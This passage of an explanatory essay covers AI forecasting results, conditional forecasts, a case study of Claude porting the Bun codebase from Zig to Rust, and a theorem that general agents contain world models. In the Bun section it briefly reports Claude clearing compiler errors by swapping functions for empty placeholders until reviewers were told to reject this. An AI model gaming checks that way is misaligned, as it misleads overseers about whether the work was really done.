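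Drawing level here means the difference was too small to detect statistically. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) makes this point and compares tournament wins to exhibition matches, which are less strict than a head-to-head test. Its author works with Preseen, one of the companies in the Cup, so his caution goes against his own interest. He thinks AI judgement is still generally worse than human judgement, but the systems make up for it with research. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. It can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He has also seen such systems misapply probability and rely too heavily on their own reasoning.

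The startups also point to profits from betting. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. This is weaker evidence than the tournament results, because the news rarely covers people who lose such bets.

These results are evidence against the claim that systems built on language models can't evaluate the world. Most of the winners rely on extra software, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the winners.

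A chess program chooses a move by comparing what will happen after each one. Choosing an action outside games similarly requires not just ordinary forecasts but conditional ones, which estimate how likely an outcome is with and without the action. Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in late 2026 thought the systems had improved but remained below the best human forecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

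Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Recessions are more common after a central bank cuts interest rates, because banks cut rates when they expect a downturn. The forecast "if the bank cuts rates, a recession is more likely" can therefore be right even if the cut itself makes a recession less likely. Similarly, chess players who give up their queen on purpose usually win, because they do it only when it works. A model that learned just this pattern would give up its queen too often. A chess program can correct this error by testing the sacrifice in many positions, but nobody can run such tests on an economy.

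### Half a million lines of code

Language models have acted most on their own in software, and Kreinin made a prediction about this area that we can now check. In August 2025 he wrote that language models would never handle large code bases "autonomously", because they would need a model of the program and can't even keep track of chess pieces. He meant "never" in the sense that the formula for a straight line will never describe a parabola, so in his view more training wouldn't help.

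Eleven months later, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) described a project that comes close to a direct test. Bun is a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Sumner wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Working with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, he had a version that passed all of Bun's tests 11 days after starting on the first file. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he has an interest in the project's success.

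The work went in stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the result down as a guide. Claude also worked out when each part of the program should release its memory.
2. After a trial on three files, Claude translated all 1,448. One copy of the model wrote each new file and two others looked for mistakes in it.
3. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. Some 64 copies of Claude divided these up and fixed them.
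4. Finally, Claude ran the tests and repaired whatever failed. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

Sumner monitored the process for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions and let Claude redo the work. At one point Claude was getting rid of compiler errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, so he had the reviewing copies reject such workarounds. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

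Some outside evidence suggests that the result works. Prisma, a company that runs its hosting service on Bun, tested the new version and found that a serious memory leak was gone. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, which shows that the new version was already in wide use. The Bun team officially released the new version as *Bun 1.4* (2026) on 20 August.

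On a strict reading, Kreinin's prediction arguably still holds, since an engineer supervised the work and stepped in several times. His reason for it looks much weaker, because Claude made changes across a very large program that had to fit together, and they did. But a translation needs less of a model of the program than Kreinin probably had in mind. The old code specified, file by file, what the new code should do, so nobody had to decide what Bun should do.

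Bun also had most of what a game provides. The files hold the complete state, the compiler enforces the rules of the language, and a program can run as often as needed. On one system the tests made 1.39 million separate checks. Claude could therefore run the program to find out what it would do instead of having to predict it, just as a chess program finds the result of a move by playing it on its internal board.

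The mistakes that got through occurred where this feedback was missing. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and then broke, all since fixed. In one, the Zig code put a necessary step inside an assertion, a check that a condition holds. Zig runs that step in every version of the program, but the nearly identical Rust command is left out of the version users receive, so the step was left out too. The fault didn't show in the developers' own version. Claude had copied the text correctly but got its consequences wrong, which is the kind of error Kreinin would expect.

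A harder test of his prediction would be to have the model change a large program with few tests and no earlier version to copy, so that it had to work out what a change would break before making it.

### A theorem about general agents

So far the evidence has come from particular systems. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, no system could be good at a wide range of long tasks without a model of its environment.

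The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and receives a goal, which is either a sequence of at most $n$ sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. The agent can work in any way and be trained by any method.

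Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to another given state. The theorem says that one can work out an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's choices alone, with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.7 and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible on goals with 101 sub-goals, the estimate is off by at most 0.07. With 1,001 sub-goals, the maximum error is about 0.02.

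The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens with probability 0.7 when pushed. It has to push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt. Its first action must show whether it is choosing the goal that the door opens at most $r$ times or the goal that it opens more than $r$ times, and it succeeds if the chosen goal is met. The robot can't change the probability that the door opens, so it should choose the more likely goal.

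| $r$ | Door opens at most $r$ times | Door opens more than $r$ times | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most 8 |

A good robot switches at $r = 7$. An observer who knows nothing about the door can conclude from this that it opens about seven times in ten. The estimate is more precise with longer sequences and less precise if the robot sometimes chooses badly. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

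Richens and colleagues also show that the result fails for agents that only pursue immediate goals. To open a door with a single push or pull, a robot needs to know which works more often, but not how often either works. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. The model's error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

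Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in an older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, is the agent's own policy, which could be to do the same thing in every state. The theorem therefore shows much less than the claim it is often quoted to prove, which is that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it.

The most obvious objection to the new theorem is that its goals are practically bets on the transition probabilities, so an agent that bets well unsurprisingly has information about them. The researchers think other kinds of task would also be enough, but they haven't proved it. They also state that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Probes of game-playing networks left the same question open, and researchers needed interventions to answer it.

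Rare events are another weak point. If $P$ is 0.001, the agent in the example above could be off by 0.005, nearly five times the true value. A very capable agent could therefore still be badly wrong about something that seldom happens, as KataGo is about rings of stones.

The theorem's assumptions fit a board game better than the world outside it, where people rarely see the full state of anything and the rules of an economy change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state, and to less general agents than the original theorem requires.

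Nobody has shown that GPT or Gemini meets the theorem's conditions, so the theorem doesn't show that either has a world model. But a language model that became reliable at long and varied tasks in an environment of this kind would have to contain an accurate transition function, whatever it had learned from. This rules out the position that a model could become that reliable while knowing only what people tend to say. The same condition applies to the systems that Sutton and LeCun would build instead. No agent can reliably reach distant goals in a world whose responses can't be learned, however the agent represents the state.
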